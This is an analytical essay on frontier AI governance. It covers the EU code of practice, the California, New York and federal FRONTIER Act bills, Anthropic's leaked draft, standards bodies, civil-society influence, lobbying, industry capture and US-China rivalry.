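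Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, campaign groups and copyright holders, helped to prepare the code, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). That was too many people to negotiate a text line by line, so the European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the drafts. The groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards.

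Work began at the end of September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March. After each draft, participants sent written comments and discussed the text in meetings. The chairs then decided what to change. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which some campaign groups considered an unfair advantage. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

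The list of risks that developers must assess changed a good deal along the way. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination. Companies complained that the drafts went beyond the Act, and the March draft made discrimination an optional topic, to the dismay of civil society groups. The final code names four risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
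- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Developers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over which of these to pursue.

Supporters of stricter rules won a requirement for independent outside evaluation. It doesn't apply if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The public may see only summaries of a company's framework and model reports, while the Commission's AI Office receives much fuller versions.

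The code has probably changed what at least one company assesses. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework but later included harmful manipulation in its document for regulators.

### What signing gives a company

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

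Meta, which did not sign the code, has the same duties under the Act as the companies that did. A signatory can follow the code to show that it meets those duties, while a non-signatory has to devise another method and persuade the AI Office that it is adequate. Mondaq warns that non-signatories may face closer scrutiny, and adds that following the code doesn't remove all legal risk for signatories. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

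The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office collected information and held technical talks with developers about their practices. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The Act also lets the Commission restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. For models already on sale before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, and developers will have replaced many of them by then.

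A company with annual revenue of €50 billion could be fined at most €1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. That is enough to make following the code worthwhile, but perhaps not enough to make a developer give up a lead of several months. The power to withdraw a model from the market is probably the stronger threat.

These powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge how the Commission will use them. Under another recent law, the Digital Markets Act, the Commission fined Apple and Meta about 13 months after opening cases against them.

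### Published frameworks as duties in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and must not retaliate against employees who raise serious safety concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

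Under SB 53, as under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds for the level of danger at which it must stop, but breaking a published framework is now against the law.

In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and said that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If vague wording protects a company from a fine, its lawyers have a reason to make the next version of its framework vaguer. SB 53 could therefore improve compliance with frameworks while making them less precise. Minimum requirements for their content, like those in the EU code, reduce this risk.

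New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than SB 53, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

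In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic supported both laws, and later Illinois's SB 315, even though none was as strict as he now wants. In 2023 and 2024, he argues, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would provide evidence for better rules later. He thinks the time for those rules came in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed how dangerous AI could be for cybersecurity. He now compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any model that fails its tests.

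### The contest over federal law

Congress has spent longer arguing about state AI laws than considering serious federal ones. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The ban included no federal rules to replace the state ones. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Later proposals offer federal rules in exchange for overriding, or "preempting", state ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. They introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act, now the main AI safety bill before Congress. In a statement from Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Peters argues that uniform standards are better than a "fifty-state patchwork".

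The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill targets. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and apply their general laws.

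In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. At the end of November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. His outline is much less detailed than the two bills.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft | Amodei's November outline |
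|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies; an emergency order needs an imminent catastrophic risk | For a block, a foreseeable and imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | For the speed limit, a new model that advances the frontier |
| Evaluator | A licensed private organisation for the biggest developers; an annual compliance audit for other large ones | A private evaluator that registers with the Commerce Department and certifies itself | Evaluators inside the company, with access like an employee's |
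| Power to block | The commerce secretary can issue an order, which the developer can challenge | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to build stronger ones |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day per violation; up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, and prosecution if wilful | Anthropic's June framework recommended fines that rise with repetition and with global revenue | Companies would remain liable in court for harm they cause through carelessness |

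Both bills use California's measure of catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles Clark and Hadfield's scheme for licensed private regulators. An organisation that wants a licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it would test developers. The government would have to revoke the licence if models the organisation had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The organisation would also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. These rules would give evaluators a strong reason to report problems, provided that officials can spot lax evaluators.

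The bill also defines adequate protection loosely. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits could pass with a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, since the expected loss would be $50 billion. An aircraft regulator would not approve a plane on that basis. The developer and its customers could also receive much of the benefit, while everyone bears the risk.

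The FRONTIER Act's coverage also has gaps. A developer counts as "large" only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years and earned more than $50 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its models only to build better ones would avoid most of the duties, but would still have to report critical incidents and obey emergency orders. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold that would cover such a laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion a year. Anthropic also set the computing threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Act's, and suggested moving to a test of capabilities as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Officials could raise the Act's computing threshold but not lower it.

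### The argument over Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill was weaker than the framework it was based on. In June, the company suggested licensing evaluators and, in important cases, assigning the best ones to developers at random so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. It wanted Congress to override state law only in return for a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures. The October draft left out licensing. It allowed developers to pay evaluators as long as the amount didn't depend on the result, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price.

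Critics objected even more to how hard it would be to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also have prevented state courts and legislatures from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, concluded that the draft would probably make blocking a model harder than it is under existing law.

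The draft had some advantages over the FRONTIER Act. Hashim praises its rules on security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates research. But the draft would never have let officials set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the regime.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He promised to give states a clearer role in evaluator standards and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. He also accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the California threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that some AI disasters cannot be reversed, so the government must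 be able to take a model down before the case is argued in court.

The FRONTIER Act deals with both worries fairly well. The secretary could issue a provisional order immediately if the danger left no time for notice, but the order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require written findings and would last 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. The developer could demand a fast hearing where the government would have to justify the order. A mistaken or politically motivated block would still be expensive, but it would be temporary, while a release of dangerous weights may be permanent.

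By the end of November, Amodei was asking for much more than his company's draft did. He wrote that any federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, and would accept federal law overriding state law only on the specific things the federal law already covers.

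None of the proposals is close to becoming law. The *FRONTIER Act* went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

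Even if the FRONTIER Act passed quickly, it would take time to change what developers do. If it became law in July 2027, officials would have until about the end of that year to write the licensing rules, and large developers would have until July 2028 to publish their frameworks.

### Technical standards and their speed

Laws often leave technical detail to standards bodies, which are slower still. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. A working group of experts drafts it, national standards organisations comment and vote, and the group revises the draft before a final vote. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, new AI computing capacity would grow sixteenfold in those three years.

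A standard can avoid becoming outdated by describing how a company should manage risk instead of setting required test scores. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, for example, requires a company to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct problems. These requirements still make sense as AI becomes more capable. But a certified company can still build a dangerous model, because the certificate shows only that the company has a functioning management system.

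In the EU, late standards have helped delay the law. In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to prepare standards for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions. The two bodies missed the 2025 deadline, and the Commission cited the delay when it proposed postponing the rules. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates as December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules for frontier models stayed on schedule, partly because the code of practice served in place of a standard. Drafting the code took less than ten months, which suggests a temporary process with independent drafters can be several times faster than a permanent standards body.

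The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can publish guidance without a vote by national delegations. Because it also tests frontier models, it can learn which methods work before recommending them. The guidance is voluntary, but legislators can give such documents legal weight. A Texas law in force since January 2026, for example, gives companies a defence if they substantially follow NIST's framework for managing AI risks.

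### The standards body proposed at the G7

In June 2026, the heads of several AI companies joined G7 leaders at their summit in Evian, France. Demis Hassabis called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". A single set of requirements would cost companies less to meet than many different ones, and it would also apply to their rivals.

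Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments and civil society help write the standards, and that the standards be enforceable. Brookings, a US research institute that receives donations from Google and Meta, distinguishes technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, from standards for how companies behave. It warns that a body limited to technical standards would solve the companies' problem while letting governments appear to act.

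Brookings suggests behavioural standards that mostly concern competition, such as fair access to models and computing power. These would do little to control dangerous capabilities. But the same institutions could enforce rules on testing, and Brookings gives two examples from finance of standards that gained force without a treaty.

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. Teams from other countries inspect each member's laws and practice. FATF publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as risky. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund study, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being placed on the milder "grey list" reduces capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. Listed countries often change their laws to get off the list.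 It is less clear how much money laundering this has prevented, since a government can pass a law and barely enforce it.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for how much capital banks should hold against losses. Central banks founded it in 1974, though Brookings dates it to after the 2008 financial crisis, which led to its third set of standards, Basel III. The committee has no legal power, so once its members agree on a standard, each country's regulators make it binding on their own banks. Those regulators have strong powers to enforce it, but the committee can do little about a member that falls behind. In 2014, it judged the EU "materially non-compliant" with parts of Basel III, and the EU faced no formal penalty.

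An AI standards body would at first lack the means of enforcement that FATF and the Basel Committee could rely on. FATF's lists work because banks everywhere already check their customers and fear losing access to the dollar. Basel's standards work because every major country already had a bank supervisor that could close a bank. An AI standards body would have to wait for national regulators with similar powers, or persuade cloud companies, insurers and large customers to refuse to work with developers that failed its tests.

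### When strict rules spread and when they weaken

Developers operate across borders, so one government's rules can affect companies and governments elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules through global markets the Brussels effect. The effect is strongest when the market is too large for companies to abandon, the regulator is competent, and making separate versions of a product costs more than following the strictest rule everywhere.

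Suppose a developer earns a yearly profit of 100 in the EU and 400 elsewhere. If the EU requires a safety test that costs 10, the developer pays for it because leaving the EU would cost 100. The test examines the model itself, so people in other countries also benefit when the developer fixes problems the test reveals. If the EU instead requires a three-month wait before release, waiting in the EU costs about 25 and waiting everywhere costs 125, so the developer delays only the EU release.

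Rules about training, testing, security and disclosure should therefore spread more easily than rules about release dates. Developers train a model once for all markets, and anyone in the world can read a report that California requires. But companies can easily vary release dates by country. In 2024, Meta withheld an image-processing version of its Llama model from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty, and released it elsewhere. Amodei's proposed wait before AI can help build its successor would partly avoid this problem because it applies to research inside the company. A company could still try to move the research abroad, but that would be harder than changing a release date.

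Legislators also copy each other, which can weaken rules as well as strengthen them. The definition of catastrophe in California's SB 53 appeared in the federal bill within a year. But critics of New York's stricter bill could also point to SB 53 as an alternative, and New York dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

Governments sometimes weaken or delay rules because they expect others to do so, and each can defend its own delay as a response to another's. The EU, for example, has twice postponed its new Basel III capital rules for banks' trading, most recently to January 2027, because US regulators were slow to adopt theirs and European banks feared a disadvantage.

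AI companies use the same argument. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to postpone major parts of the AI Act for two years to protect Europe's competitiveness. The Commission later postponed the high-risk rules but kept its timetable for the frontier-model rules. This may be partly because the high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses that use AI, while most of the developers subject to the frontier-model rules are American.

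Federal preemption would end competition among US states. A strong national law would protect people in states without their own rules and stop developers from playing legislatures against each other, but a weak one would prevent California and New York from setting higher standards that companies then follow nationwide. The FRONTIER Act is stricter than California's SB 53 on outside evaluation, blocking and fines, so overriding state law would be a loss mainly if Congress failed to update the act. California's legislature can amend its law every year, while Congress has yet to pass its first law on frontier safety.

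## The influence of NGOs and the risk of industry capture

Campaign groups helped legislators develop California's SB 53, which the FRONTIER Act would partly override. In 2024, Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action sponsored a stricter bill, SB 1047. As sponsors, they helped State Senator Scott Wiener develop the bill and argued for it in public. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 followed a year later, and Encode was again one of its sponsors.

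Civil society groups do several things that companies and governments do less willingly, such as drafting norms and grading companies in public. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, asked a panel of independent experts to grade seven AI developers. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to control AI as capable as people. Recruits and journalists can use a grade more easily than a long safety framework, but the panel depended heavily on what companies chose to disclose.

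NGOs also help people sue. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used its product heavily. The non-profit Tech Justice Law Project helped bring the case. In May 2025, the judge let most of the case proceed. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that autumn and settled in January 2026. Other lawsuits and new state laws were also putting pressure on the company, so Garcia's case only partly explains its decisions.

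Opponents of data centres have had the clearest success with voters. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November 2026. These votes could slow AI development by restricting the supply of computing power, though that was probably not most voters' aim. A Gallup poll found that 70% of Americans oppose data centres in their area, mainly because of concerns about the environment and their quality of life.

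### What two public letters changed

The best-known public warnings about AI are open letters. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute used one to call for a six-month pause, but no developer paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

The letter had more effect on legislators. In April 2023, 12 members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act replied that they agreed with the letter's core message. They promised rules for very powerful AI and called for an international summit. The Act later gained rules for general-purpose models, and Britain held a summit that November, but the success of ChatGPT might have led to both without the letter.

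In October 2025, the institute went further and published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised its own statement in 2023, reported in its newsletter that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and politicians from left and right. In a poll released at the same time, about two in three US adults said that nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable.

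Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and others objected that the statement didn't explain how a ban would work. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that agreement on a goal can motivate people to work out the details. That is a fair defence of a first step, but developers have not accepted the goal. Eleven months later, the six companies that signed the White House Accord promised to supervise their work on superintelligence but not to stop it. The statement may have made it easier for AI company employees to call for a slower pace in July 2026, though by then they had more immediate reasons for concern.

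### The Partnership on AI

Campaigners can also work with companies instead of criticising them from outside. The Partnership on AI has more than 100 members, including developers, universities, media organisations and NGOs. It has published voluntary guidance on AI-generated media and on releasing large models safely, and it launched a public database of AI incidents.

A 20-person committee helped choose the topics in the Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026*. The committee includes staff from Google, Microsoft and Apple, as well as from NGOs such as WITNESS and Data & Society, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The priorities include secure protocols for AI agents, standard templates for documenting models, and mutual recognition of audits between countries. None of them would limit how capable a model may be or when a company may release it.

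Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. Baidu, the first Chinese company to join, left the same year.

In *Global Consensus on AI is Fragmented. PAI has a Plan*, the Partnership on AI (PAI) calls itself an "honest broker" that can make progress through industry standards and regional partnerships while governments disagree. This is plausible for standards that companies want anyway, such as a common format for documentation, but less so for restraint that would hurt their business, because PAI has difficulty asking for sacrifices from companies that can leave at any time.

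### Who could attend the New Delhi summit

Governments now routinely promise to include civil society in AI summits. According to *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), the February 2026 summit in New Delhi was more open than its predecessors. Civil society played a limited part at Bletchley Park in 2023. In Paris in 2025, it was represented on the steering committee but had restricted access to the main summit. India admitted the general public, set up working groups and put civil society sessions on the official programme.

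Some of these sessions were substantial. Global Partners Digital's *Reflections from MAP-AI* (2026) describes two events held on 16 and 17 February. At the first, participants mapped the growing number of bodies that work on AI rules. The second drew more than 400 people and included a discussion of how audits, standards and incident reports could make developers accountable.

Heads of state and senior executives attended on the day of the prime minister's speech, but civil society was not allowed in. Being there would probably not have given NGOs much say, since governments normally negotiate a summit's declaration before their leaders arrive. More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration. Hickok and colleagues object that it did not address human rights or create a way to track voluntary promises. They found little connection between the sessions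 open to civil society and governments' decisions.

They want the summits to have:

- a permanent coordinating body, with an open process for choosing hosts and an agenda that lasts several years;
- a way to check at each summit whether participants have kept earlier promises;
- a standard procedure for collecting contributions from outside government and using them;
- working sessions that bring officials, companies and civil society together.

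Hickok and colleagues helped run the larger of the two events, so they have an interest in such sessions gaining influence. Two of them work for the Global Network Initiative, whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft as well as NGOs.

Civil society was also poorly placed to use the access it had. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) argues that the summit covered almost every AI topic, which made it hard to build a coalition around any of them. It suggests that NGOs concentrate on a few achievable aims, such as red lines for certain uses and standard incident reports.

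Equal participation can also mean less influence. Governments, companies and NGOs take part as equals in the UN's Internet Governance Forum, but the forum can't make decisions, as Abifadel, Djima and Hamilton (2025) point out in *Multistakeholder Approaches to AI Governance in Geneva*. They also had trouble getting companies to talk. Although Microsoft was their partner, only one of their 20 interviewees came from the private sector.

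### How capture works

Industry capture occurs when companies control the process that makes the rules meant to govern them. It can happen without bribery because officials need information that companies hold. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that detailed rules for a complex industry require detailed knowledge, which soon goes out of date, and that US agencies are short of AI specialists. Officials therefore ask developers what is feasible, and a developer can answer truthfully without mentioning the option that would cost it most.

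Companies also have a stronger incentive to take part. Suppose a rule would cost five developers $200 million each and give 300 million people extra safety worth $10 each. The public would gain $3 billion, three times what the developers would lose. But each developer could justify spending many millions to stop the rule, while no member of the public would spend more than $10 to support it.

Influence can also work through people's careers. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) describes how AI companies sponsor conferences, fund doctoral students and pay academics who publish under their university's name. They also hire former officials. Cédric O, once France's minister for digital affairs, later advised Mistral AI and held shares in it. A researcher who hopes for a grant from a company, or an official who hopes for a job there, may become more sympathetic to it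 without being asked to.

Birhane and colleagues sorted such tactics into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Their study shows how varied the tactics are, but it doesn't measure how well they work. Two people labelled each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, then settled the rest by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles taken from a collection researchers had shared with each other, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. The 27 mechanisms include governments adopting the industry's view of an issue, which officials may sometimes do because the industry is right.

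### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on US federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same period, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Technology companies spend €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million in 2023, and have about 890 full-time lobbyists there, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

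Many of these companies also lobby on other subjects, such as privacy and competition, and the totals don't show what a company asked for. According to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Anthropic spent more on lobbying in Washington than OpenAI in the first half of 2026 ($3.53 million compared with $2.22 million), but Anthropic had supported several state safety laws.

Election spending was larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the 2026 midterms. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Most of that money came from two rival networks.

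| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary in New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

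*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The head of one safety group told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but in the Bores race, the side that wanted stricter rules spent more. Much of that side's support came from a developer, however, so the contest was partly between two sections of the industry.

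Neither network's spending achieved much. Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. In the general election, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline".

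Campaign money can influence legislators even when the candidates it supports lose. A legislator who saw a network spend $8.1 million against Bores may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and that decision would not show up in election results.

### Whether influence shows in the text

Researchers find it hard to prove that companies' efforts change the wording of a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. It tested one theory of capture, that companies gain an advantage by giving officials more technical evidence than anyone else does. But in comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited 2.4 times as many.

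This doesn't measure how officials used what they received, and companies have other ways to reach officials, such as private meetings. Tran and colleagues also review research on federal rules in general, with mixed results. Susan Yackee and colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. A study of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may discuss comments partly to protect a rule from a later court challenge.

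Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the European Commission's 2025 proposals to loosen its digital laws, including the AI Act, with the industry's demands. Seven of the eight major changes closely matched what large technology companies or their lobby groups wanted, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). These matches don't prove that lobbying caused the changes. For example, the Commission had its own reason to postpone the rules on high-risk AI, since the technical standards were late. A stronger test would also count the demands the Commission refused and compare drafts from before and after its meetings with companies.

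### The case for and against including companies

Critics argue that multi-stakeholder processes make companies' preferences look like a consensus. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state committees on AI, finds that industry appears to have played the most central role in most of them, even though their reports praised inclusion. Similarly, developers had their own workshops with the drafters of the EU's code of practice. If NGOs attend but can't change the result, their presence mainly makes the result harder to criticise.

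Others reply that rules written without developers don't work. The first version of SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Makers of open-weight models objected that they couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers, so Wiener limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. He later also accepted Anthropic's suggestion that the state should not be able to sue over careless safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. Officials need their own expertise to distinguish requests that correct a mistake, as the first did, from requests that weaken a bill, as the second did.

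Groups other than companies can also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a powerful central AI regulator would attract lobbying from many interest groups. Licensed professionals, for example, could lobby for a rule requiring one of them to review any AI output that competes with their work. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) adds that civil society groups and, increasingly, academics can capture regulation.

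NGOs also depend on donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded many AI safety groups, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. These ties don't make the groups' positions wrong. But NGOs are unelected, and they disagree about what the public needs. Some want rules to focus on catastrophes, while others care more about discrimination or surveillance.

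### Remedies for unequal power

Publishing drafts and the reasons for decisions is probably the easiest way to reduce the risk of capture. The experts whom Newsom appointed after his veto released a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises the feedback and explains how the final text took it into account, but it doesn't identify who made each suggestion. Including the names would let outsiders trace a change to the company or NGO that wanted it, although some respondents might then be less frank.

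Many groups also need money to study a long draft. California's utilities regulator pays customer advocacy groups for their work if they make a "substantial contribution" to its decision. AI regulators could do the same and charge developers for it. Paying after the decision rewards useful work, but small groups might not be able to wait for the money, and officials would decide whose contribution counted.

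Wider publicity for consultations may also help. *Lost in Translation* (2025) found that the mix of respondents in three countries varied with how each government asked for comments. It reports that firms sent 106 responses to one Australian consultation on AI, while non-profits sent 65.

Reserving seats for NGOs helps only if the seats come with votes. In the Forest Stewardship Council, the environmental, social and economic groups each hold a third of the votes, so companies can't outvote everyone else. But a company that dislikes the result can leave, as timber companies did when they set up a rival scheme. An AI body with the same voting rules would need to offer something developers can't get elsewhere, such as a certificate that the law or large customers require.

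Everyone who takes part should disclose their interests. Roel Dobbe, a co-author of the capture study, proposes declarations of conflicts of interest in rule-making and at scientific conferences, along with public money for groups that document capture (Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat*). Campaign Legal Center wants rules that make election money easier to trace, but thinks the real solution is to end unlimited spending by companies and billionaires. US courts treat such spending as protected speech, so ending it would take a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court reversal.

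## Rivalry and cooperation between states

Governments go easy on AI companies partly because of campaign money and lobbying, but also because they worry that another country will build more powerful AI first. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). When China's president, Xi Jinping, urged safeguards at the White House in September, Trump resisted them (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*).

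Companies can also cite competition with China to defend their own speed, but this argument supports less than they usually claim. China already requires developers to test and register public chatbots before launch, so an American rule requiring tests before release would not necessarily burden US companies more than their Chinese rivals. The argument is stronger against a rule that slows research, because China has no such rule.

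Governments also compete for investment. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 with no penalties for companies, and its government wants Japan to be the most AI-friendly country in the world. At the Paris summit that February, France announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI. On the summit's last day, the European Commission said it would withdraw a proposal to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. Its stated reason was that it expected no agreement, so competition for investment is at most part of the explanation.

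### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Supporters argue that a longer lead over China gives American developers time to be careful. This is true in principle, but only if developers use that time to work on safety, and the controls may also make the race more hostile.

In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the safety level a leader can hold is its lead divided by its rival's enmity. Export controls can increase both. If they increase the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.33. Controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. Nobody can measure either quantity, so two people can agree that controls slow China down and still disagree about whether they reduce the danger.

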